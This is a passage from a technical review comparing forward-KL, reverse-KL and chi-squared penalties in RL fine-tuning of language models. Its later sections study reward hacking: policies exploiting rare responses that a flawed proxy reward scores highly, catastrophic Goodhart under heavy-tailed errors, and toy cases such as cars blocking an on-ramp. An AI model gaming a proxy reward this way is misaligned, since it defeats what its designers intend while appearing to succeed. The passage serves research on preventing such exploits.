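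| Training on BIRD | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL, all questions | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2, mastered questions | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Forward KL, mastered questions | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
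| Jensen–Shannon, mastered questions | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon kept the mathematics score at about its original level. The reverse-KL run lost almost 12 points, more than the runs with no penalty did. On BIRD itself, the two KLs scored nearly the same, so the advantage of forward KL appeared on tasks unlike the training data.

The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues trained on mathematics. For Llama, the average multi-attempt score fell from 55.1 to 49.6 with reverse KL but only to 54.4 with forward KL. For Qwen, it rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and to 70.4 with forward KL. Accuracy, measured as the average score per attempt, was also about a point higher with forward KL than with reverse KL for both models.

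The paper also describes a model built to solve database questions in five styles. After training with reverse KL, most of its 32 samples per question were in a single style. Training with forward KL preserved considerably more of the variety.

### The case that direction is secondary

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what the objective would produce if training solved it perfectly. Under reverse KL, the answer for any two responses is

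$$\log\frac{q(a_1)}{q(a_2)}=\log\frac{p(a_1)}{p(a_2)}+\frac{r(a_1)-r(a_2)}{\beta}.$$

In the formula, coverage depends on reward gaps, reference probabilities and β. With β = 0.001, a value developers use, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same reference probability. The objective itself specifies this policy, even though it looks collapsed.

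When two responses earn the same reward, the last term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The forward-KL formula has the same property, since equal rewards give equal denominators. If the reference model is a thousand times more likely to produce one correct solution than another, the trained policy will be too, under either penalty.

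If the rewards differ, β decides which response comes out ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a policy over 100 possible outputs, two of which stand for rival good answers. One has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. The other has a reward of 1.0 but a log-probability of −5.95, which makes it about a seventh as likely. Setting the two final probabilities equal gives

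$$\beta=\frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05-(-5.95)}\approx 0.132.$$

In the simulation, the reverse-KL policy likewise favoured the familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the better-rewarded one at β = 0.10. The forward-KL policy can also switch, but the switching point depends on Λ and so can't be calculated from the two answers alone.

They also prove that a forward-KL penalty does not make training minimise a forward KL to any fixed target. Suppose such a target h existed. Reducing KL(h‖q) pushes up the probability of response a in proportion to h(a)/q(a), while the penalised objective pushes it up by r(a) + βp(a)/q(a). For the two to agree up to a positive scale k and a constant c, the target would have to be

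$$h(a)=k\beta\,p(a)+\big(k\,r(a)+c\big)\,q(a).$$

This expression contains q itself, so the target would change whenever the policy did, except in the trivial case of equal rewards for all responses. With reverse KL, the target is the posterior, which is fixed. So the argument that extends from mass-covering fits to forward-KL penalties doesn't work as it stands. A forward-KL penalty changes the ordinary policy gradient by adding β times the gradient of supervised learning on the reference model's responses.

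Their alternative, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the penalty alone and changes the reward. In each batch it takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, the anchor z. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{p(z)}{p(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the reverse-KL formula cancels p(y), so all good responses end up with the same probability.

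GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2". Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA settled on a single answer. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often while earning the same reward, and this worked with either direction of the KL penalty.

Qwen3-1.7B was trained on open-ended chat prompts and scored by a reward model not used in training. It scored 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA using reverse KL, and 1.60 with MARA using forward KL. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with reverse KL, and 4.62 with forward KL, though a measure of diversity in meaning didn't improve. Forward KL beat reverse KL by little more than the margin of error. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for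 the standard method, but any difference in a broader measure of chemical variety was within the noise.

MARA relies heavily on the reward being right. If the reward model gives a high score to a strange response that the reference model almost never produces, MARA makes that response as likely as a good one.

### A test with right and wrong answers

To see how the claims differ, suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, giving one correct answer 15% of the time and another 5%. The reward is 1 for either correct answer and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.1.

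| | Reference | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 15% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Second correct answer | 5% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| All wrong answers | 80% | 0.02% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Reverse KL produces 99.98% correct answers and forward KL produces 92.2%, but both keep the ratio between the correct answers at three to one. With a yes/no reward, the direction changes only how far training goes, which matches the earlier result that all f-divergences agree for a yes/no cost. Raising β to 0.26 for reverse KL makes its policy identical to the forward-KL one. An experiment that uses the same β for both directions therefore changes the effective strength of the penalty along with its direction.

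The example also makes the observed loss of coverage puzzling. Under either penalty, the best policy is more likely than the reference model to answer each question correctly, so its multi-attempt score on the training questions should be higher for every number of attempts k. If the trained model's score falls instead, training didn't reach the best policy.

Kruszewski and colleagues similarly consider the target sound and blame the loss of diversity on fitting a restricted network to it with reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target itself. They disagree partly because they mean different things by diversity. Suppose the reference model favours one correct proof over another by a thousand to one. A policy that keeps this ratio is faithful by Kruszewski and colleagues' standard, but GX-Chen and colleagues would consider it collapsed.

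### What else could explain the gains

Li and colleagues' forward-KL runs differed from their reverse-KL baseline in more than the direction of the penalty. For the baseline, they trained on all the questions with reward and penalty together, and estimated the penalty from the current model's samples. For the forward-KL runs, they split the questions into mastered and unmastered, removed the penalty from the unmastered ones, and replayed correct answers from the reference model.

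The run with α = 0.2 helps separate the effect of the KL direction from that of the split and the stored answers. It is close to reverse KL but uses both the split and the stored answers. It scored 57.9 in mathematics, three quarters of the way from the reverse-KL baseline to the forward-KL run. On Spider it scored 80.1, no better than the baseline, and scores improved only as α increased, to 82.5 at 0.5, 83.6 at 0.8 and 85.7 for forward KL. The split and the stored answers could therefore account for most of the mathematics result, but not for the Spider result.

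Even the trend in α doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the penalty's strength changes too. Li and colleagues kept its coefficient at 0.01 throughout, and the same coefficient does less to restore an answer the policy has almost stopped giving when the divergence is closer to reverse KL.

Rehearsal seems to explain much of the effect. Minimising forward KL on stored answers is the same as supervised learning on those answers, and Li and colleagues describe this version as a form of experience replay. When the Jensen–Shannon version rehearsed about a quarter of the questions, its 16-attempt scores were 72.4 on BIRD and 84.1 on Spider. When it rehearsed all of them, those scores rose to 76.6 and 90.3, but its single-attempt accuracy on BIRD fell from 62.8 to 57.4, below GRPO's. The amount of rehearsal changed these scores more than the choice between forward KL and Jensen–Shannon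 did.

The baseline also may not have used reverse KL. Li and colleagues say their baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that GRPO may have been estimating forward KL by accident. A later section covers this and other estimation errors.

Shared parameters matter most for the mathematics scores of the models trained on database queries. That training included no mathematics questions, so neither the reward nor the penalty applied to them, and the formulas for the best policy don't constrain how the model answers them. Any change in these scores came from changes to weights that both tasks use, and the formulas can't predict it.

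The **path of training** may matter too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse gradient ascent on expected reward, with the logits as the parameters. The ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_i}{q_j}=q_i A_i-q_j A_j,$$

where the advantage A is the outcome's reward minus the current average. When two correct answers have the same advantage, the more common one grows faster simply because the policy samples it more. In the example above, training on reward alone takes the correct answers from 3 to 1 to more than 38 to 1 by the time 99% of responses are correct. Sinha and colleagues cancel the effect by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region while their method covered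 all four.

This drift would explain why most of the collapsed runs in the "1" or "2" experiment ended at "1" but others ended at "2". The reference model preferred "1", and the best policy would have kept that preference, so no choice of β makes always answering "2" the best policy.

A KL penalty resists the drift, and here direction makes a real difference. Gradient ascent on the penalty term alone changes the logit of response a at these rates:

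$$\text{forward: }\ \beta\,[p(a)-q(a)],\qquad \text{reverse: }\ -\beta\,q(a)\Big[\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\Big].$$

As q(a) approaches zero, the reverse-KL pull disappears while the forward-KL pull approaches βp(a). Suppose the second correct answer has fallen from 5% to 0.01% while the first has risen to 99%. Forward KL then pulls the second answer back about sixty times as hard as reverse KL does. Both penalties give the same mix of correct answers at the optimum, but a run with reverse KL can spend a long time away from it. Forward KL has this advantage only if training samples from the reference model, because the trained model rarely produces the second answer.

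This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two positions. GX-Chen and colleagues are right about where the objectives lead, and Li and colleagues found a method that reduces forgetting during training, though their experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the direction of the KL penalty.

### Results that don't favour a forward-KL penalty

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports an ablation in which reverse KL did better. The method, FRPO, adjusts the training signal for each token by the penalty on that token and on everything that follows it, because an early token affects which later ones the model will reach. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, one set of runs had these scores with 16 attempts per question:

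| Benchmark | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL led on five of the six benchmarks. When the researchers subtracted an average penalty from the training signal, its lead shrank to about 1.5 points on average, and forward KL was well ahead on MATH500. They suggest that forward KL keeps the model's answers more random than is useful for mathematics.

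These are multi-attempt scores, and Li and colleagues found forward KL superior on scores of this kind. The results may conflict because FRPO estimated both KL directions from the trained model's own samples, so its forward-KL runs replayed no reference answers. That would fit the rehearsal explanation, although the experiment covers one small model and the AIME scores are noisy.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents its method, DMPO, as an approximation to forward KL in the term's other sense, a fit to a target built from rewards. DMPO keeps GRPO's usual reverse-KL penalty and adds a second loss. For each group of sampled responses, this loss defines a target proportional to the exponential of the reward and uses squared error to move the model's relative preferences towards it.

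On hard optimisation puzzles, DMPO achieved a solution quality of 43.9% in text, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% with images, compared with 38.4%. Its average accuracy in mathematics was 44.5%, compared with GRPO's 42.5%. On other visual reasoning tasks, the image-trained model led GRPO by only 0.3 points.

These gains don't show that a forward-KL penalty helps, since DMPO doesn't use one. They may not be due to its forward-KL fit either, because DMPO also changes the goal, much as MARA does. Its target gives equal weight to responses with equal rewards, however unlikely they are under the reference model. The comparison with a Jensen–Shannon loss can't show whether the forward-KL fit helps, because one score appears to come from the text puzzles and the others from the image puzzles.

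Kruszewski and colleagues offer cleaner evidence about the fitting loss because they varied only the divergence used to fit a 7-billion-parameter model to a fixed target, the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions. The model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Training with a loss near forward KL produced the model that solved the most problems within 256 attempts. The model trained with a loss very close to reverse KL matched one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt and solved fewer problems overall.

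In one of their baselines, GRPO with a strong KL penalty towards the original model (β = 0.1) kept far more problems solvable than GRPO with no penalty. Only three problems became unsolvable with the strong penalty, the same number as with a fitting loss near forward KL. A developer who sees coverage fall under a weak reverse-KL penalty can therefore try strengthening the penalty before changing its direction.

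### Choosing a direction for safety

None of these experiments measured harmful behaviour. A model scores better on the mathematics and database tasks by keeping its rare correct answers, whereas safety training often has to remove rare bad ones. The evidence that forward KL preserves more of the reference model is therefore an argument for it only where that model's behaviour was already safe.

Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are harmful, the reward is 0 for those and 1 for the rest, and β is 0.1. The best forward-KL policy still gives about 910 harmful responses per million, while the best reverse-KL policy gives fewer than one. A much smaller β would lower the forward-KL figure, but it would also weaken the penalty on other departures from the reference model. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off in their method, which preserves diversity but follows the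 checker less strictly. They note that this carries little risk in theorem proving but could be more worrying when aligning a model.

Reverse KL also does more to limit new behaviour. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best forward-KL policy can give responses that the reference model never gives, if those earn a higher reward than anything it does give. Forward KL can also make very rare responses common. For example, suppose an exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best reverse-KL policy uses the exploit 0.015% of the time. The best forward-KL policy uses it 80% of the time, because taking probability evenly from all the ordinary responses adds little to forward KL. Training would have to sample the exploit first, but the penalty would then do little to stop it from becoming common.

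The best argument for forward KL is that it strongly penalizes the loss of safeguards. Suppose the reference model refuses 5% of a certain kind of request, and training on a new task removes those refusals entirely. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, reverse KL rises by only 0.05, whereas forward KL becomes infinite. A reward for finishing tasks may give no credit for refusals, warnings and admissions of uncertainty, so a weak reverse-KL penalty can let them disappear.

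These considerations favour reverse KL as the general penalty when the reward may be flawed or the reference model sometimes does harm. Forward KL is better suited to preserving particular responses that someone has already checked. Li and colleagues' design stores only answers that passed a test, which suggests a way to combine the two. A developer could store the reference model's appropriate refusals and safe answers, apply forward KL to those, and keep a reverse-KL penalty on the rest of training. The forward-KL term would then train the model to keep a harmful response only if the check had missed it.

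## Guarding against rare exploits of a flawed reward

Training on a proxy reward sometimes ends in reward hacking, where the policy scores well on the proxy but badly on what the designer cares about. In many cases the reference model almost never showed the exploited behaviour, so nobody had examples to check the reward on. A penalty for moving away from the reference model helps only if it is large enough when the policy makes a rare behaviour common.

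### What each distance charges for a rare response

Take an exploit that the reference model produces once in a billion responses. Training raises it to one in a hundred and keeps the relative proportions of all the other responses. With p for the exploit's reference probability and q for its new one, and with q small but much larger than p,

$$\text{reverse KL}\approx q\Big(\log\frac{q}{p}-1\Big),\qquad \text{forward KL}\approx q,\qquad \chi^2\approx\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

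The table gives the exact values when the exploit ends up at 1% from different starting points.

| Reference probability of the exploit | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| One in a million | 0.082 | 0.010 | 100 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 0.010 | 100,000 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 0.010 | 100,000,000 |

Forward KL levels off at about 0.01 as the exploit's original probability shrinks, so it eventually stops depending on how rare the exploit was. Each further thousandfold drop in that probability raises reverse KL by about 0.07 and multiplies chi-squared by a thousand.

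These penalties determine how much reward an exploit needs before the best policy uses it. Suppose every other response earns the same reward. For the best policy to use the one-in-a-billion exploit 1% of the time, the exploit must earn about 1.01β more than the others under a forward-KL penalty, 16β more under reverse KL, and 20 million β more under chi-squared. KL is half of chi-squared for small changes, so a fair comparison would halve β for chi-squared, but the exploit would still have to earn 10 million β more.

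Chi-squared penalizes excellent answers that the reference model almost never gave as heavily as it penalizes equally rare exploits. It therefore suits a designer who distrusts the reward most on the answers that the reference model gave least often.

### How a heavy-tailed reward defeats the KL

The weakness of reverse KL becomes severe if the reward occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value of a response and X is the reward's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

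$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all } s>0.$$

Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is not.

Their main theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, multiplying each of them by the same factor. These responses earn at least t each, so together they add about c or more to the average reward, no matter how large t is. With T(t) for the reference model's chance of exceeding t, the reverse KL is approximately

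$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,T(t)}.$$

A heavy tail makes log(1/T(t)) grow more slowly than t, so the whole expression goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose rewards start at 1 and exceed t with probability t⁻³, so the average reward is 1.5. Setting c = 10 raises the average by 15 at every threshold in the table.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t: reference → new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
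|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ → 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² → 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ → 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 10⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ → 0.001% | 15 | 0.00029 | 10⁸ |

The first row is the one-in-a-billion exploit again. In the rows below it, the policy uses rarer and more extreme exploits, and its reverse KL from the reference model shrinks. Since a given gain can be achieved with as little KL as we like, the reward minus β times the KL has no upper limit for any β.

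By a companion theorem, a small KL keeps the average of any light-tailed quantity close to the reference model's. So when real value V is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while their real value stays almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend the theorem to language models, using the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text.

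A KL penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed. If the reward in the example followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 0.87, a rise of 15 would need a reverse KL of at least 150. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then real value grows without limit as the designer weakens the KL penalty.

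Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give a case in which V is normally distributed and the reward is noisy for middling responses (V between −1 and 1) but exact for all others. Although both V and the noise are light-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a middling response with large positive noise, so selecting for higher scores never pushes average real value much above 1.

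The other distances fail under different conditions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what chi-squared allows:

$$\text{rise in average reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. In the example, σ² is 0.75, so no policy can gain 15 with a chi-squared below 300. The limit disappears if the variance is infinite, as it is when the tail falls more slowly than t⁻², and the same construction then defeats chi-squared too. Forward KL is weaker than either. It costs about c/t whatever the shape of the tail, so any reward without an upper limit defeats it, including a normally distributed one.

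In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL limit with a limit on Rényi divergence. Higher orders of this divergence weight large probability ratios more heavily. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as the order approaches 1 it becomes reverse KL. They prove that a limit at any order above 1 caps the proxy reward for a class of tails that includes some heavier than exponential but not power laws. In their fine-tuning experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on a reward model, higher orders kept the proxy closer to a more trusted reward than KL did.

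Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist at low KL, but note that a training run may never find them. They expect reward and KL to grow together under a fixed penalty, which may still improve real value. They are more worried about capping the KL or adjusting β to hold it at a target, because within a fixed KL limit, a policy gains more proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme than by improving quality.

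Bounding the reward removes the problem by capping the reward a rare exploit can get. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the policy by a reverse KL of 0.15 can't raise the average reward by more than 0.28. But bounding can do harm when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would lose its incentive to avoid huge losses if its designer clipped the reward.

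### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

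Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama's log-probability for it was −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a reverse KL of 13, far too little to justify that divergence under a KL penalty. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence that its errors are light-tailed.

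*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reasons to treat such tests with caution. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates stayed stable as the threshold for "the tail" changed. Zhou studied toxicity scores rather than reward models and found that tail estimates mislead easily. The tail index is positive for heavy tails and near zero for exponential ones. With 2,000 prompts, only 100 of which counted as tail data, two conditions differed by 0.28 in this index. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

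The scale of the score also mattered. Toxicity probabilities gave tail indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would suggest very heavy tails, but the fitted curves matched the data poorly for three of the four models. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the fits passed and every index was zero or slightly negative. Since rescaling can change the apparent tail this much, a developer should test the reward on the scale that training will use.

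A heavy tail may also cause no visible harm at modest levels of optimisation, so a developer who sees none can't conclude that harder optimisation is safe. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates best-of-N selection, in which a model samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With normally distributed errors, true quality kept improving up to N = 512. With errors from Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail, true quality eventually fell when the distribution had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. At 30 degrees of freedom the tail is still a power law and the theory predicts a fall, but none appeared by N = 512.

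The available evidence favours light tails on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed there, so they had to make the tails heavy artificially. This supports using KL for mild optimisation near familiar text, but provides little evidence about the strange text that stronger optimisation might reach.

Papers define "heavy tail" differently. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), rewards have a maximum, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to it. The method estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and adjusts how it selects among sampled responses, moving between the exponential reweighting that goes with reverse KL and the linear reweighting that goes with chi-squared. Because the rewards are bounded, catastrophic Goodhart in Kwa and colleagues' strict sense can't occur, even on the heavy-tailed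 prompts.

### A guarantee from chi-squared

A different approach avoids assumptions about tails and asks only that the proxy be a reasonable guide to the reference policy's own behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward R̃ r-correlated with the true reward R if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r.$$

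Here J is the discounted average reward per step, and each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. Outside the situations the reference policy usually encounters, the proxy may be wrong by any amount. Reward hacking is then defined as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

A learned reward can meet this condition. If its mean squared error over the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

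Their central theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, for any policy that never does anything the reference policy never does:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

The proof is short. Let Z and Z̃ be the true and proxy rewards after subtracting their reference averages and dividing by their standard deviations. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used above limits how far a new policy can move that average:

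$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]-r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]\le\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Rearranging gives the theorem.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared of 1, the bound guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The proxy can rise by at most 1 at that distance, so the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.95, and the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.15.

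For the exploit whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, chi-squared is 100,000. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by 190 standard deviations for the bound to be positive. In the example with the t⁻³ tail it rises by only 17, so maximising the bound would reject that policy. A KL term can't replace the chi-squared term, because in the same example the KL goes to zero while the proxy gain stays at 15. Kwa and colleagues note that this weakness remains when KL compares the states visited rather than the actions.

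Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so any policy that actually maximises the bound has at least as much true reward as the reference policy. However, the bound may not guarantee any improvement. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. Chi-squared preference optimisation, covered in a later section, applies the same divergence to training on human comparisons.

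### Why a distance between actions can miss the damage

The theorem uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. A time-averaged distance between their actions can't replace it, because small changes in action can add up, as they do in the insulin example.

Suppose a machine starts in a normal state, and at each step the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of switching it permanently to a degraded state. With a discount factor of 0.999, the machine spends half its discounted time in each state. A new policy raises the chance of switching to 0.2% per step. The reverse KL between the two policies' actions in the normal state is only 0.0004, but the normal state's share of discounted time falls from a half to a third. If the discount factor moves closer to 1 and both switching chances shrink in proportion to its gap from 1, this KL approaches zero while the shares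 stay the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a task of this kind in their impossibility proof. The true reward is higher in the normal state, while the proxy is higher in the degraded one. In other states, which the policy can't influence, the two rewards agree often enough to be positively correlated overall. For any f-divergence between actions, and any rule fixed in advance for turning it into a penalty, they find a version of the task where a harmful policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective.

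Part of the failure comes from averaging the reverse KL between actions over steps. If it is summed over the discounted future instead, it is never smaller than the reverse KL between occupancy measures. In the example, the sum is 0.13 and the KL between occupancy measures is 0.06. A strong enough penalty on actions therefore limits drift in the states the policy visits, but it has to be stronger for longer tasks. A penalty that strong also blocks changes in action that don't affect where the policy ends up.

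### The comparison in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, each with a proxy that invites hacking:

- In traffic control, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy rewards average speed, so the cars learn to block an on-ramp and keep the motorway clear.
- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
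- Glucose monitoring is the insulin task from the first section.
- In the gridworld, a tomato-watering robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered.
- In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the truth.

A penalty on actions is easy to compute, but nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in tasks of this size. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. The method subtracts a multiple of that ratio from the reward at every step, updates the policy, and then retrains the discriminator.

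For each method, the table gives the median true reward and standard deviation over five random seeds at the best penalty strength. Higher rewards are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands. "State occupancy" compares only the states visited.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
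| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
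| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |

Having any penalty mattered most. Without one, the policy did far worse than the reference policy everywhere. Every penalty, at its best strength, avoided this in the median run, although the huge spread for state-occupancy KL in traffic suggests that at least one seed still failed badly.

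KL beat chi-squared in five of the thirteen direct comparisons. Three of these compared penalties on actions, in the pandemic, glucose and gridworld tasks, and the differences were small. The other two compared penalties on state occupancy, in the traffic and pandemic tasks. KL's pandemic score of −10.24 was the best of any penalty in that task. Chi-squared beat KL in all four comparisons that used state-action occupancy.

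We can compare the two choices using the four penalties that measure either actions or state-action occupancy. For each choice, we average the effect of switching it over both settings of the other.

| Environment | Gain from replacing actions with state-action occupancy | Gain from replacing KL with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pandemic | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Glucose | 25.9 | −0.05 |
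| Gridworld | 1.73 | 1.11 |

Measuring states mattered more than the choice of divergence in all four environments, and it helped under both divergences every time. The gap is very large for glucose, where the action penalties never beat the reference policy, while KL and chi-squared on state-action occupancy ended within 1.3 of each other. The gridworld is the strongest case for chi-squared, but even there chi-squared helped only when the penalty measured occupancy.

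The RLHF result is weaker than the theory might suggest, because chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread across seeds for KL. Chi-squared's results varied less from seed to seed, though, and across the environments it tended to work over a wider range of strengths. The wider range matters because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength using the true reward, which a real developer can't see.

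### Better discriminators and worst-case rewards

In theory, an occupancy penalty becomes enormous for states and actions the reference policy never visited. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with the original method still visited them. They trace this to the discriminator, which received only a few updates in each round of training and so underestimated the ratio. When they trained the discriminator more thoroughly and changed nothing else, these visits fell sharply.

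Even the better discriminator flagged no unfamiliar behaviour for any policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks, which Liu and colleagues say could mean that it failed to detect rare events. A developer using an occupancy penalty therefore needs to check the discriminator separately, for instance by testing whether it flags behaviour that the reference policy is known never to show.

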